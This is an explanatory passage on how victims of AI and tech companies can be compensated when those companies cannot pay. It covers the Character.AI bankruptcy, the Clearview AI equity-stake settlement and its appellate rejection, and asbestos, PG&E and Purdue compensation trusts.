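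A bankruptcy estate can also sue to recover money that the company gave away before it filed. The estate must show that the company either meant to keep the money from its creditors or received too little in return when it was insolvent or left with too little capital. Federal bankruptcy law covers transfers made up to two years before the filing, and most state laws cover four. The Google deal came 26 months before the filing, so only state law could still apply.

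A claim against Google would be difficult because the $2.7 billion it paid hardly looks too low. If Character.AI itself bought out its shareholders, those payments would be easier to challenge, since a company that buys back its own shares gets nothing its creditors can use. The shareholders could reply that the company was solvent at the time, and another rule protects many payments for shares when the money passes through banks. The company can also sell the right to bring such a case. Disney is buying "certain Company claims" along with its license. Buyers sometimes do this so that nobody can later use the claims against them.

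Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, shows how much victims' compensation can depend on getting money from a company's owners. Members of the Sackler family, who owned it, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the decade or so before its bankruptcy. They offered to pay up to $6 billion if the court protected them from lawsuits by victims who had not agreed to the deal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bankruptcy courts could not grant that protection. A new settlement in 2025, which did not bind victims who refused it, was worth $7.4 billion, according to Law360's *2025's most notable state AG activity by the numbers*. The Sacklers still had billions to offer, but a start-up's creditors may find no one with that much money.

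### The case for letting the company fail

There is a case for letting a company like Character.AI go bankrupt with no special remedy. Its remaining owners will probably lose their investment, which warns investors in the next company. Creditors of the same rank get equal treatment, and the process is quick, with about 80 days from the filing to the planned completion of the sales. Bankruptcy may also improve companies' behavior, as it seems to have done among the polluters that Ohlrogge studied.

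Selling assets free of claims can also help victims. If the old claims followed the app, buyers would offer less or stay away, as most of the 28 did before the bankruptcy. Selling it without those claims brings in more money, which victims with recognized claims share with the other creditors.

This argument works less well when harm is spread across many people. Most users have not filed claims, so a higher price mainly benefits lenders, suppliers and state governments. The warning to investors is also weaker than it looks, because many early shareholders reportedly sold their stakes in 2024, and most of the staff moved to Disney on pay averaging about $923,000 a year. Investors in another start-up could reasonably conclude that they should sell before anyone sues.

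The harmful product can also survive. Character.AI's new owner, Smirks and Pangs, will be liable for harm it causes itself, but it will start without most of the old debts and with a product it bought cheaply. Octave's fund set up Smirks and Pangs for this purchase, and the company may own little besides the app. If the chatbots injure more people, those victims may also face a company that cannot pay.

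## What happens when victims are paid with shares in the company?

A company with little cash may still have valuable shares, and it can issue more of them at almost no cost. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed an "equity fine" in the *Michigan Law Review* article *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. A court that wanted to impose a very large fine would order the company to issue new shares to a state fund for crime victims. The shares would be worth as much as the cash fine needed for deterrence, and the fund could sell them when it liked.

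Coffee saw two problems with cash fines, which payment in shares was meant to solve. First, a company can pay only the cash it has or can borrow, while its share price also reflects the profits investors expect. Second, large cash fines hurt people who did nothing wrong, because a company may lay off workers or close plants to pay them. If the company pays in new shares, it keeps its cash and equipment. The cost falls on the existing shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the same business. In a start-up, these shareholders are often the founders, who made the decisions.

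Suppose a start-up has $20 million in cash and a $500 million valuation, and owes its victims $100 million. If it has 100 million shares, it can issue 25 million more to the victims. They then own a fifth of the company, worth $100 million on paper, and the company still has its $20 million in cash.

Paying in shares can also make a company more careful. Without that option, victims may settle for whatever cash the company can spare, because a larger demand might destroy it. Suppose this start-up's app has a 20 percent chance of causing $200 million of harm, and a $10 million precaution would cut that chance to 10 percent. If the start-up expects to settle for $20 million in cash, it will skip the precaution, because its average cost is $4 million without it and $12 million with it. If it expects to hand over $200 million in shares, it will take the precaution, because its average cost is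 $40 million without it and $30 million with it.

Payment in shares cannot give victims more than the company is worth, though, so the $50 million company with the same app would still skip the precaution even if it expected to hand over every share. A settlement in shares can also let owners keep most of what they would have lost if the victims had forced the start-up into bankruptcy.

### The terms of the Clearview AI settlement

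Lawyers for the people in Clearview AI's face database negotiated a version of Coffee's idea. After *The New York Times* wrote about the company in January 2020, people sued it in several states, and a panel of federal judges sent eleven of the cases to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. Settlement talks in 2022 failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment that Clearview said it could not afford. According to the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, some lenders had a security interest in the technology Clearview used, so they would have collected before the victims in a bankruptcy. The mediator, retired judge Wayne Andersen, concluded that the class might win at trial and still collect almost nothing.

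When the two sides met again in early 2023, they agreed from the start that the victims would need a stake in the company. Coleman approved the resulting deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, set her approval aside in July 2026. Judge Hamilton's opinion for the court, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), describes the terms.

Clearview would have owed the class a payment equal to the value of 23 percent of the company as of September 6, 2023, rather than actual shares. This gave the victims no votes, whereas Coffee had expected a large block of voting shares to worry managers, since an outsider could buy it and attempt a takeover. If Clearview later sold new shares to investors, the class's percentage would shrink in the same way as the founders'.

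Clearview would have had to pay if it listed its shares on a stock market, merged or was sold. Sidney Schenkier, a retired magistrate judge whom Coleman appointed as "settlement master", could also get money without waiting for any of these. He could sell the class's stake to another investor at a "commercially reasonable price", or he could demand cash by September 30, 2027, equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the final approval of the deal.

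Schenkier had to choose the best of these options for the class. He could inspect Clearview's books, interview its managers twice a year and find out the prices investors paid each other for Clearview shares. He owed the class a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in its interest. Hamilton compared this to the duty of a pension trustee, who must act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters.

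People who filed valid claims would have divided the money according to where they had lived. Illinois residents would have received ten shares of the fund each, because they could sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Residents of California, New York and Virginia would have received five, because their states have broader laws on privacy or the use of a person's picture. Everyone else, whose main claim was unjust enrichment (that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense), would have received one.

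Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already permanently barred it from giving private companies access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. That settlement also kept Clearview from serving Illinois government agencies for five years and let Illinois residents opt out of search results. Clearview could still sell searches to police forces in the rest of the country. Everyone in the class who had not opted out would have given up their claims in return for the stake.

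### What each victim would have received

The parties valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the 23 percent stake worth $51.75 million. Coleman approved lawyers' fees of 39.1 percent of the fund, or about $20.2 million at that value. That would have left about $31.5 million for the victims, before administrative costs and small payments to the people who represented the class.

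The settlement administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, according to the Northern District of Illinois. With 65,000 claims, the average payment would have been about $485, and with 125,000 it would have been about $252. But these averages hide the differences between states. Suppose 100,000 people had valid claims, half of them from outside the four favored states:

| Where the claimant lived | Claimants | Shares each | Payment each |
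|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 20,000 | 10 | $788 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 30,000 | 5 | $394 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 50,000 | 1 | $79 |

The payments look reasonable only because so few people claimed. Nobody knows exactly how many Americans are in the database, but Coleman wrote that the class covered most of the country. If the class had 200 million members, an equal split of the $31.5 million would give each of them 16 cents. If the class was that large, at most one member in 1,600 filed a valid claim.

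One reason is that Clearview has people's faces but not their names or addresses, so the administrator could not write to anyone. The administrator instead bought online advertisements and search listings and sent out a press release. It estimated that these reached 70 percent of American adults an average of 2.6 times each. But most people pay little attention to online advertisements, and the search listings appeared only 23,714 times in six weeks.

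The number of claims would not have changed what Clearview paid. At 23 percent, Clearview gave up a far larger share of its value than bigger companies have over face data. Facebook settled a similar case for $650 million, less than 1 percent of its market value.

The $51.75 million was also only an estimate, and the class might have had to take the 17 percent of revenue instead. Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue between March 2025 and September 2027, or about $120 million a year, for that option to match the estimate. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* describes a $9.2 million contract with US immigration authorities in September 2025. If Clearview earned all of that money before the deadline, the contract would have added about $1.6 million to the fund. If the company's total revenue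 had averaged $20 million a year, the fund would have received $8.6 million, or about $5.2 million after lawyers' fees.

### Why victims and states objected

Eighteen class members filed sixteen objections. One objector, Lee, wrote, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." She wanted the company to stop what it was doing and did not want a small part of its profits. Others complained that they could not tell what their claims would be worth.

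The consumer group Public Citizen represented two class members from outside the four favored states, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* summarizes their argument that the deal effectively made victims endorse the practice they were suing over. They also argued that victims would give up a wide range of claims and might get neither money nor an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something.

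Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal. They argued that nobody knew Clearview's true value and that the lawyers' fee was too high. On appeal, a group of states said the deal was unfair without an injunction and that Clearview should at least have to let everyone in the country opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025). They also contrasted the deal with other privacy settlements, which had all guaranteed a definite sum (Biometric Update, *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*).

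Coleman had rejected these objections. She took the low number of opt-outs, only 1,008, as a sign that few people opposed the settlement. That is weak evidence, since people who never noticed the advertisements could not opt out or object. Her other reasons were stronger. The objectors had not identified any law that Clearview was still breaking, and the states themselves did not want to stop the police from using the database. She thought Congress and state legislatures should decide whether to allow such databases.

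### Why the Seventh Circuit rejected the deal

The appeals judges also had misgivings when they heard the case in January 2026. But Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*, reports that they pressed the objectors' lawyer to suggest a fair alternative, given that Clearview might go bankrupt and pay nothing.

In his opinion, Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims through a stake in the company. The stake's value was uncertain, but the realistic alternative was a substantial risk that Clearview would go bankrupt, leaving the class as an unsecured creditor. The stake could also gain value, and the lawyers would be paid only when the class was. Andersen had said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

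The court also accepted a settlement without an injunction. The Illinois law could not support a nationwide order, and the ACLU settlement already limited what Clearview could do under that law. People outside the four states relied on unjust enrichment, for which courts ordinarily award money, and the objectors could not find a biometric data class action in which a court had granted an injunction on that basis. Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business, so the class would probably have had to win at trial to get an injunction, and by then the company might have run out of money.

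The court took the moral objection more seriously than Coleman had, but held that its weight depended on the strength of the victims' legal claims. Their privacy claims were untested, and the objectors had not shown that Clearview's current business clearly broke any statute. The objection might carry more weight against a company that was clearly still breaking the law.

The court could not accept how the class had divided the money. Every class representative who asked Coleman to approve the deal came from one of the four favored states. They also belonged to the nationwide class, but they had no reason to bargain for the people who would get only one share. In the example above, giving those people two shares each would raise their payments from $79 to $140 and cut the payment to each Illinois claimant from $788 to $700, so an Illinois representative would lose money by helping them.

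Hamilton thought equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents, who had the strongest claims, and he did not say that the ratio of ten, five and one was wrong. But the court had no way to tell whether the ratio was fair, because nobody had negotiated only for the one-share group. That group needs its own representative and its own lawyer, but not separate ones for each state.

He also raised a problem with the 17 percent option. If no sale or stock-market listing had happened by September 2027, Schenkier would probably have had to take the cash, so this option set the minimum the class was likely to get. Coleman had never looked at Clearview's revenue, so she had not calculated that minimum. If the parties bring back a similar deal, she will have to calculate it.

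### The eight people who refused

All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement. The lead lawyers, from Loevy & Loevy, replaced them with four new representatives, who joined the case in May 2024, after the main terms had been negotiated. Each of the four could receive up to $1,500 extra.

It is hard to know how much the eight refusals were about the deal itself. A lawyer had left Loevy & Loevy, taken these clients with him, and fought the firm over control of the case. The firm accused him of trying to "maximize his personal economic stake", which he disputed, according to Biometric Update's *Lead in BIPA class action against Clearview is firm, not breakaway attorney*. Loevy & Loevy suggested that the eight had refused because their lawyers preferred other strategies, including settling for an injunction alone, suing Clearview's customers, and continuing the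 case until the company went bankrupt.

The last of these would have meant giving up most of the money, but some victims may have wanted that, as Lee did. Hamilton called the replacement of all eight a potential "red flag" and told Coleman to consider why they were replaced if the parties settle again.

### What has happened since

Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that the ruling sent the parties back to negotiate. They can agree on quite different terms. There was no public sign of a new settlement by early December 2026.

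The value of any stake keeps changing. A separate California lawsuit against Clearview is due for trial on March 1, 2027. In Britain, the company is fighting a fine from the data protection regulator and argues that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Victims with a stake would lose money if a regulator made Clearview delete their data, as many of them wanted.

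Clearview is also developing a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates, according to *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026). If police forces bought it, the stake would be worth more, and the people in the database would have less privacy.

### Schaack's case for and against

Margaret Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025), which Hamilton cites, is the most detailed analysis of such deals. She calls them future stakes settlements, a name the lawyer Jay Edelson coined. She thinks that they can be useful but that Coleman should not have approved this one.

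In her view, the main benefit of paying victims with shares is that it makes companies with little cash worth suing. Class action lawyers are paid only if they win money, so they have little reason to sue a start-up that cannot pay unless they can take part of a stake that may grow in value. Victims may also receive more than the company could afford to pay today.

Schaack also argues that the payment can grow with the harm, because each new customer who searches Clearview's database may violate people's privacy again, and more customers make the company more valuable. This link is fairly loose, since police searches doubled to two million in the year to June 2024, but the company's value could have fallen over the same period if the searches made no profit. The class would also be paid only once. If Clearview listed its shares in 2027, the class would be paid then and get nothing for searches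 in 2030.

The drawbacks she describes include uncertainty and delay. Victims cannot easily decide whether to opt out if they do not know what they are giving up, and some would prefer a smaller sum now. The deal might also discourage new investors, which would reduce the value of the stake.

Her concern about deterrence is more serious. Start-ups may worry less about a payment years away than about being forced into bankruptcy. She thinks much depends on investors, who may push companies to be careful if the investors dislike sharing ownership with victims.

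The deterrent effect also depends on how the company caused the harm. If a company was careless with an otherwise harmless product, losing 23 percent of its value is a strong reason to be more careful. But Clearview's whole business depends on photographs that it collected without asking. Even if its founders had known that they would lose 23 percent, they could still have expected to keep most of a $225 million company. Another company considering a similar business might decide that the loss was worth it.

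### Four safeguards

Schaack proposes four safeguards for courts that review these settlements:

| Safeguard | How the Clearview deal did |
|---|---|
| Refuse approval unless the company is close to bankruptcy, the stake should pay more than bankruptcy would, and no other kind of settlement would work | Probably passed |
| Check the forecast of the stake's value, with help from independent experts | Passed, if the confidential figures were right |
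| Protect the stake from losing value through the company's later decisions | Failed |
| Deal with the moral problem, through an injunction and a way for victims to sell their shares | Failed |

The first safeguard is meant to stop healthy companies from using these deals as cheap loans, since the deals let a company keep its cash and pay later. Clearview probably needed the deal, because Andersen had seen its accounts and Clearview's lenders would have been paid first.

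On the second safeguard, she had to assume that the forecast was sound, because the accounts were confidential. She was somewhat reassured that the lawyers had agreed to be paid from the same fund as the victims. But the $225 million figure was based on documents that Clearview had supplied, and nobody had bought the company at that price. The appeals court's ruling partly supports her, since it requires Coleman to look at the company's finances herself.

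The third safeguard concerns dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and existing holders own a smaller percentage of it. Dilution doesn't reduce the value of their stake if investors pay a fair price. If Clearview was worth $225 million and investors put in another $75 million for new shares, it would be worth $300 million. The class's 23 percent would fall to 17.25 percent but still be worth $51.75 million.

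New investors in start-ups often ask for preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. This can reduce what victims receive if the company is sold. Suppose the investors who put in $75 million held preferred shares and someone later bought Clearview for $100 million. The investors would take $75 million, and the class would get 23 percent of the remaining $25 million, or $5.75 million. If the investors held ordinary shares instead, the class would get $17.25 million.

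The settlement did require Clearview to treat the class no less favorably than the founders, which gives the founders some reason to refuse bad terms, since they would lose out too. But a founder can make up for a smaller stake with a higher salary or new shares as an employee, which the class cannot do. Schaack suggests giving the class extra shares whenever the company sells new ones, so that the class always keeps 23 percent. This would protect victims better, but at new investors' expense, so fewer might invest. According to Andersen, the parties had already chosen 23 percent because a larger stake might have scared investors away.

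She would also prefer a settlement master who knows how start-ups are valued, or a team of such people. Schenkier is an experienced judge and mediator, but he would have had to decide whether to sell, wait or take 17 percent of the revenue, which is mainly an investment decision.

The appeals court disagreed with part of the fourth safeguard. Schaack says courts should refuse to approve any such deal without some limit on the company's future behavior. Hamilton held that a deal without such a limit can be fair if the victims could not have won an injunction in court. Schaack's rule would protect people better, but it might leave victims with nothing if the company would rather go bankrupt than change its business.

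### Letting victims sell to each other

Schaack's other answer to the moral problem is to let class members buy and sell their parts of the settlement among themselves. People who do not want to depend on Clearview, or who need money now, could sell to people willing to wait. In a footnote, Hamilton called this an "intriguing possible solution".

Suppose a claimant from Ohio expects $79 if Clearview is sold in a few years. Another claimant might offer her only $30 today, because the sale may never happen. If she accepted, her payment would no longer depend on Clearview's future, and the buyer would hold two parts of the fund instead of one. Clearview would owe the same total.

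The market might not work well with sums this small. If the administrator charged $10 to check and record each sale, she would lose a third of her money. There might also be few buyers, since most people who claim $79 from a class action are not looking for an investment. A market would not help the millions of people who never filed a claim, and the buyers would have even more reason to hope that Clearview grows.

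Outside investors would probably pay more, but Schaack thinks it is too early to let them buy. They could acquire much of the stake and press the settlement master to serve their interests instead of the victims'. Some might even encourage lawsuits against start-ups to get their shares cheaply.

A simpler option would be for the settlement master to sell part of the stake to an investor and use the money to pay people who want to leave early. They would all get the same price and wouldn't have to find their own buyers. But this would work only if an investor wanted a stake with no votes in a company facing several lawsuits.

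### Giving victims their own company, or a guaranteed price

Courts have approved other settlements that pay victims in shares. In *Uhl v. Thoroughbred Technology & Telecommunications* (2002), about 58,000 people owned land beside several thousand miles of railroad track where a company planned to lay fiber-optic cable. The company agreed to give some of the cable assets to a new business, Class Corridor, that the landowners would wholly own. They would vote on how to run it and share its revenue. The Seventh Circuit approved the deal even though it accepted that the new business might fail.

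Schaack points out that this gives victims something of value at the start and lets them decide what happens to it. But it only works when a company can split off part of its business. Clearview's database and its search app are of little use without each other, so the victims would have had to take almost the whole company, and its owners would probably have preferred bankruptcy. The victims would also have had to find people to run a facial recognition company, although they could have sold it or shut it down. The power to shut it down might have mattered more to people like Lee than the money.

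Another way to protect victims is to guarantee the price of their shares. In a 1989 settlement, shareholders who had sued TSO Financial received $750,000 in cash and $2.1 million of its stock. If the stock did not trade at $12 or more for ten days in a row at some point in the next four years, the company would pay them the difference between its price and $12 for each share.

This guarantee was possible because TSO's shares were publicly traded, so everyone could see the price. It also depended on the company's ability to pay. A start-up's shares usually lose value when it is in trouble, which is when it has the least money to honor a guarantee. Clearview could not have promised to make up the difference if the victims' stake turned out to be worth less than $51.75 million. The closest it came to a guarantee was the 17 percent of revenue. Clearview began setting that money aside when Coleman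 approved the deal, so the fund would grow with each sale even if the company never made a profit.

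## Can a compensation trust pay people over many years?

Clearview's victims would have received one payment, but a compensation trust collects money and pays claims over many years. So it can deal with harms that take decades to appear and companies that can raise money only gradually. American courts have approved such trusts since the 1980s, mostly for people made ill by asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral that can cause cancer decades after someone breathes in its fibers.

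### How a trust takes over the debts

*Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how companies set up asbestos trusts. A company with more asbestos claims than it can handle files for bankruptcy and negotiates a plan with its creditors. It gives the trust some mixture of cash, shares in the surviving business, promises of later payments and the right to collect from its insurers. The court then issues a "channeling injunction", which permanently bars victims from suing the company and sends them to the trust instead. By 2011, 60 companies had set up asbestos trusts, which held about $37 billion in total.

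Trustees invest the money and hire people to process claims. A committee represents victims who have already claimed, and a "future claimants' representative" acts for people who have not yet fallen ill. Trustees generally need the consent of both before they change how much the trust pays. No judge or government agency supervises the daily work.

A schedule lists the value of each disease and the evidence that a claimant needs. Only 2 to 3 percent of claims get an individual review. Many trusts reserve most of each year's money for cancer and other serious illnesses, because milder cases are far more common.

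Most trusts cannot pay the full scheduled value, so they pay the same fraction of every claim, called the payment percentage. Suppose a trust has $300 million and expects $1 billion in claims over its lifetime. Ignoring investment income, it can pay 30 percent. After it has paid $90 million on the first $300 million of claims, the trustees learn that the total will be $1.5 billion. They have $210 million left for $1.2 billion of claims, so the remaining claimants get 17.5 percent. If the trustees had known the total at the start, everyone would have received 20 percent.

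GAO found that asbestos trusts' payment percentages ranged from 1.1 to 100, with a median of 25. They can change quickly. *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (Scarcella and Kelso, 2013) lists one trust that cut its percentage from 100 to 10 in a single year. Scarcella and Kelso advise defendants and insurers, who often criticize the trusts, but they took these figures from the trusts' own documents. When a percentage rises, many trusts top up the people they have already paid, but nobody has to return money when it falls. Lawyers therefore have good reason to file claims early.

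### The conditions in section 524(g)

In 1994 Congress wrote rules for asbestos trusts into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, a company can get an injunction against separate lawsuits only if it is likely to face substantial future claims whose number, size and timing nobody can determine. The court must also find that separate lawsuits would threaten the bankruptcy plan's aim of treating all claimants fairly.

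At least 75 percent of the claimants who vote must approve the plan. This gives victims bargaining power, but a few law firms with thousands of clients can often block a plan. People with mild symptoms also far outnumber those with cancer and can outvote them.

People who are not yet ill cannot vote, so the court must appoint someone to represent them. The trust must also be able to pay similar claims in much the same way whether they arrive now or in 30 years.

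The law also requires the company to fund the trust partly with its own securities and a promise of future payments. The trust must own a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a bankrupt subsidiary, or have the right to acquire one in specified circumstances. If the business recovers after shedding its debts, the victims share in the recovery. The Ninth Circuit rejected a plan in *In re Plant Insulation* (2013) because the trust had no right to a majority. The trust would have invested $2 million for a 40 percent stake, according to Courthouse News.

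The injunction can protect the company's owners, managers, insurers and lenders as well as the company, which helps persuade them to contribute to the trust. But section 524(g) covers only asbestos, so an AI company could not use it. The company could still create a trust in an ordinary Chapter 11 plan, but it would have less protection against claims from people who come forward later.

### Manville: 100 percent, then 10, then 5

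Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and its trust began work in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) lists what the trust was to receive: $615 million from insurers, $200 million in cash and a note, 24 million new shares, $75 million a year for 24 years, and up to 20 percent of Manville's profits. *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (2002), given by the trust's general counsel, puts the whole package at $2.05 billion when the trust received it. The trust ended up with 80 percent of the company.

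Experts had told the bankruptcy court to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims by 2049. The trust received more than 132,000 by the end of 1989.

At first it paid each claim in full. It was also spending $52 million a year on unforeseen litigation, according to the U.S. District Court, E. and S.D. New York's *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995). In 1990 a court found that the trust could never pay everyone, and it stopped nearly all payments until 1995, except to people in urgent need. The 1995 judgment compared two ways of restarting them:

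| Projection to 2049 | Pay in full | Pay 10%, later 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | 71,641 | 503,921 |
| Claims never paid | 432,280 | 0 |
| Year the money runs out | 2000 | 2049 |
| Operating cost per claim, 1995–2000 | $164 under the new schedule would become $2,321 | $164 |

The judges chose the smaller payments. The trustees hoped to raise the percentage later, but in 2001 they had to cut it to 5 percent because so many new claims had arrived. Under the rules adopted in 2002, a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within two years, had a scheduled value of $350,000. At 5 percent, the trust paid $17,500. The percentage had risen to 7.5 by 2008, and Drugwatch, a commercial website, lists it at 5.1 for 2025.

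Lederer (2005), who was the trust's chief financial officer, explains in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* why the forecasts were so poor. Cancer claims were fairly predictable because they depended on how much asbestos people had breathed in. Claims for milder conditions depended more on lawyers, screening programs and the trust's own rules. They rose when the trust simplified its forms, slowed when it began checking X-rays, and surged again after claimants' lawyers challenged the checks in court. By 2005 the trust had received 163 percent more of these claims than a 1993 forecast predicted for the period.

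Even so, the trust's money lasted. In June 2000 an investor group agreed to buy Johns Manville for $2.4 billion (CNNfn, *Johns Manville OKs buyout*, 2000), but the deal collapsed that December after weak earnings. Berkshire Hathaway then bought the company for $13 a share, or about $1.92 billion (Roofing Contractor, *Breaking News*, 2000). The trust owned about 76 percent of the company by then, so its shares were worth roughly $1.5 billion at that price. By the end of 2013 the trust had paid almost $4.5 billion to victims and still had almost $1 billion, according to its annual report, as quoted by GlobalTort. Income from the business and from investments had more than doubled the trust's starting funds.

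Asbestos victims can also claim from several trusts and sue companies that are still solvent. Scarcella and Kelso calculated that a person with mesothelioma who qualified for eight payments from six trusts would have received $265,000 in 2012, down from $437,000 in 2008. People harmed by a single AI company would usually have nobody else to claim from.

### PG&E: more money than promised, and still too little

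Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment had started several deadly wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. That December, the company agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion through a trust, half in cash and half in shares. Since the fires had already happened, the trust did not have to estimate how many people would fall ill in the future.

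The Fire Victim Trust began in July 2020 with $5.4 billion in cash, and two later payments brought its cash to $6.75 billion, according to the dates and amounts in its *About The Trust*. It also received about 477.7 million PG&E shares, which had to sell for about $14.13 each to be worth the other $6.75 billion. PG&E had just sold new shares to investors at $9.50, and at that price the victims' shares were worth only about $4.5 billion.

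The trust waited for the price to rise and then sold all of its shares in nine blocks between January 2022 and December 2023. Fire Victim Trust (2023) announced that 190 million of them, sold between October 2022 and January 2023, had brought in $2.82 billion, or almost $15 each. The payment percentage rose as the cash came in and as reviewers settled more of the claims. Someone with an approved claim of $300,000, settled before the first payments, would have received:

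| When the percentage changed | Payment percentage | Payment that followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% | $90,000 |
| February 2022 | 45% | $45,000 |
| January 2023 | 60% | $45,000 |
| April 2024 | 66% | $18,000 |
| October 2024 | 70% | $12,000 |
| October 2026 (final) | 71.25% | $3,750 |

The trust ended up with just over $14 billion, more than PG&E had promised, according to ABI's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*. But the two sides had agreed on $13.5 billion before anyone had reviewed the claims, and the reviewers later valued them at $19.57 billion. If PG&E had paid the $13.5 billion in cash on the first day, and the trust had neither earned nor spent anything, victims would have received only 69 percent of the value of their claims. If the trust had sold its shares at $9.50, victims would have received about 58 percent.

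When the deal was negotiated, some lawyers told victims to expect much more. The trustee, Cathy Yanni, said full payment "was never true". Victims were also the only group that had to take shares. Insurance companies settled claims of about $20 billion for $11 billion in cash. They received a smaller fraction of their claims than victims did, but they got it sooner and without any risk from the share price.

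The trust began incurring running costs before it made most of its payments. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the trust incurred $51 million in overheads in 2020 and paid victims $7 million that year. Those overheads are small compared with $14 billion, but they would have used up all the assets of many start-ups.

### Purdue: a trust that could not protect the owners

Purdue Pharma's first plan would have sent opioid victims' claims to trusts and protected the company's owners, the Sacklers, from lawsuits, as an asbestos plan can. The Supreme Court rejected that protection 5–4 in 2024. Under Section 524, wiping out a company's debt does not affect anyone else's liability for it. The majority took Congress's exception for asbestos as a sign that courts could not create others. The dissenting justices warned that victims might now get less, because the Sacklers would pay only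 in return for protection.

The Sacklers offered more money after the ruling. Under the plan a judge approved in November 2025, they pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years, and Purdue adds about $900 million. More than 54,000 people with injury claims voted on the plan, and 218 opposed it.

Most of the money goes to state, local and tribal governments for addiction treatment and prevention. Individuals share a little over $850 million. They need proof that a doctor prescribed them a Purdue opioid, but many people who became addicted years ago no longer have their prescription records. Many of those with proof could get about $8,000 or $16,000, depending on how long they took the drug.

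The plan replaces Purdue with a new company, Knoa Pharma, which belongs to an independent foundation. States choose its first board, and the Sacklers have no role in it. Knoa will keep selling opioids under restrictions and will supply treatments for addiction and overdose. In the Manville case, by contrast, the victims' trust owned most of the business and later sold it for cash.

### When a claim is worth ten dollars

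Asbestos trusts had paid an average of about $5,300 per claim by 2010, and the average fire victim received more than $200,000. Claims that large are worth paying someone to check. Manville's streamlined system was expected to cost $164 per claim, more than 16 times what a customer would recover for a $10 overcharge. Checking a bill costs less than checking an X-ray, but even a $5 review would use up half of that customer's payment.

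Few people claim small sums. The US Federal Trade Commission studied 149 consumer class actions in 2019. In settlements that required a claim form, the median claims rate was 9 percent, and the average weighted by the number of people to notify was 4 percent. In Facebook's face-data settlement, about 22 percent of the class claimed. Facebook could notify people through their own accounts, and they could expect several hundred dollars each.

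People sometimes don't need to file claims to be paid. In 2025 Amazon agreed to refund $1.5 billion to settle allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent. It paid many customers automatically, up to $51 each, because it knew who they were and how they had used the service. An AI company could pay its subscribers the same way, but Clearview could not do this for the people whose faces it has collected, because it doesn't have their addresses.

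Suppose a company's model overcharged two million customers by $10 each, and the company can afford to put $8 million into a trust. Running the trust costs $1 million, checking a claim costs $5, and sending an automatic payment costs 50 cents.

| Method | People paid | Each receives | Handling costs | Left for other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual claims, 9% file | 180,000 | $10 | $1.9 million | $4.3 million |
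| Individual claims, 50% file | 1,000,000 | $2 | $6 million | $0 |
| Automatic payments | 2,000,000 | $3 | $2 million | $0 |
| Spending on the group as a whole | 0 | $0 | $1 million | $7 million |

If 9 percent of customers file claims, the trust can pay them in full even though it holds much less than the company owes, but the other 1.8 million get nothing. If half file, handling costs use up three-quarters of the money. Automatic payments reach everyone, but a three-dollar payment may mean little to them.

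Easy claim forms also cause problems. Experience at the Manville trust suggests that fewer checks lead to more weak claims, and administrators of consumer settlements now have to deal with software that files fake claims in bulk. A trust compensating people in a face database might have to run another face search to check that each claimant was in it.

### Spending the money on the group

If payments would be too small to send, a court may let the money go to organizations whose work benefits the victims. Lawyers call this *cy pres* ("as near as possible"). In one settlement, Google agreed to pay $8.5 million over claims that it had revealed people's search terms to other websites. The class had about 129 million members, who would have received a few cents each, so the money left after fees and expenses was to go to six organizations for work on internet privacy.

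The Supreme Court sent that case back in 2019 without deciding whether such a deal was fair. The parties later agreed on a $23 million settlement that paid people who filed claims, and the administrator estimated that each would get about $7.70. The payments were large enough to be worth sending only because most of the class was not expected to file. When a court is told that a fund is too small to distribute, it should ask how many people are likely to file claims.

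Group payments can also serve the company's interests. In an earlier privacy case, Facebook agreed to put about $6.5 million into a new foundation whose board included a Facebook executive. Chief Justice John Roberts criticized the arrangement in 2013, though the Supreme Court did not take the case. An independent trustee could choose projects with less conflict of interest.

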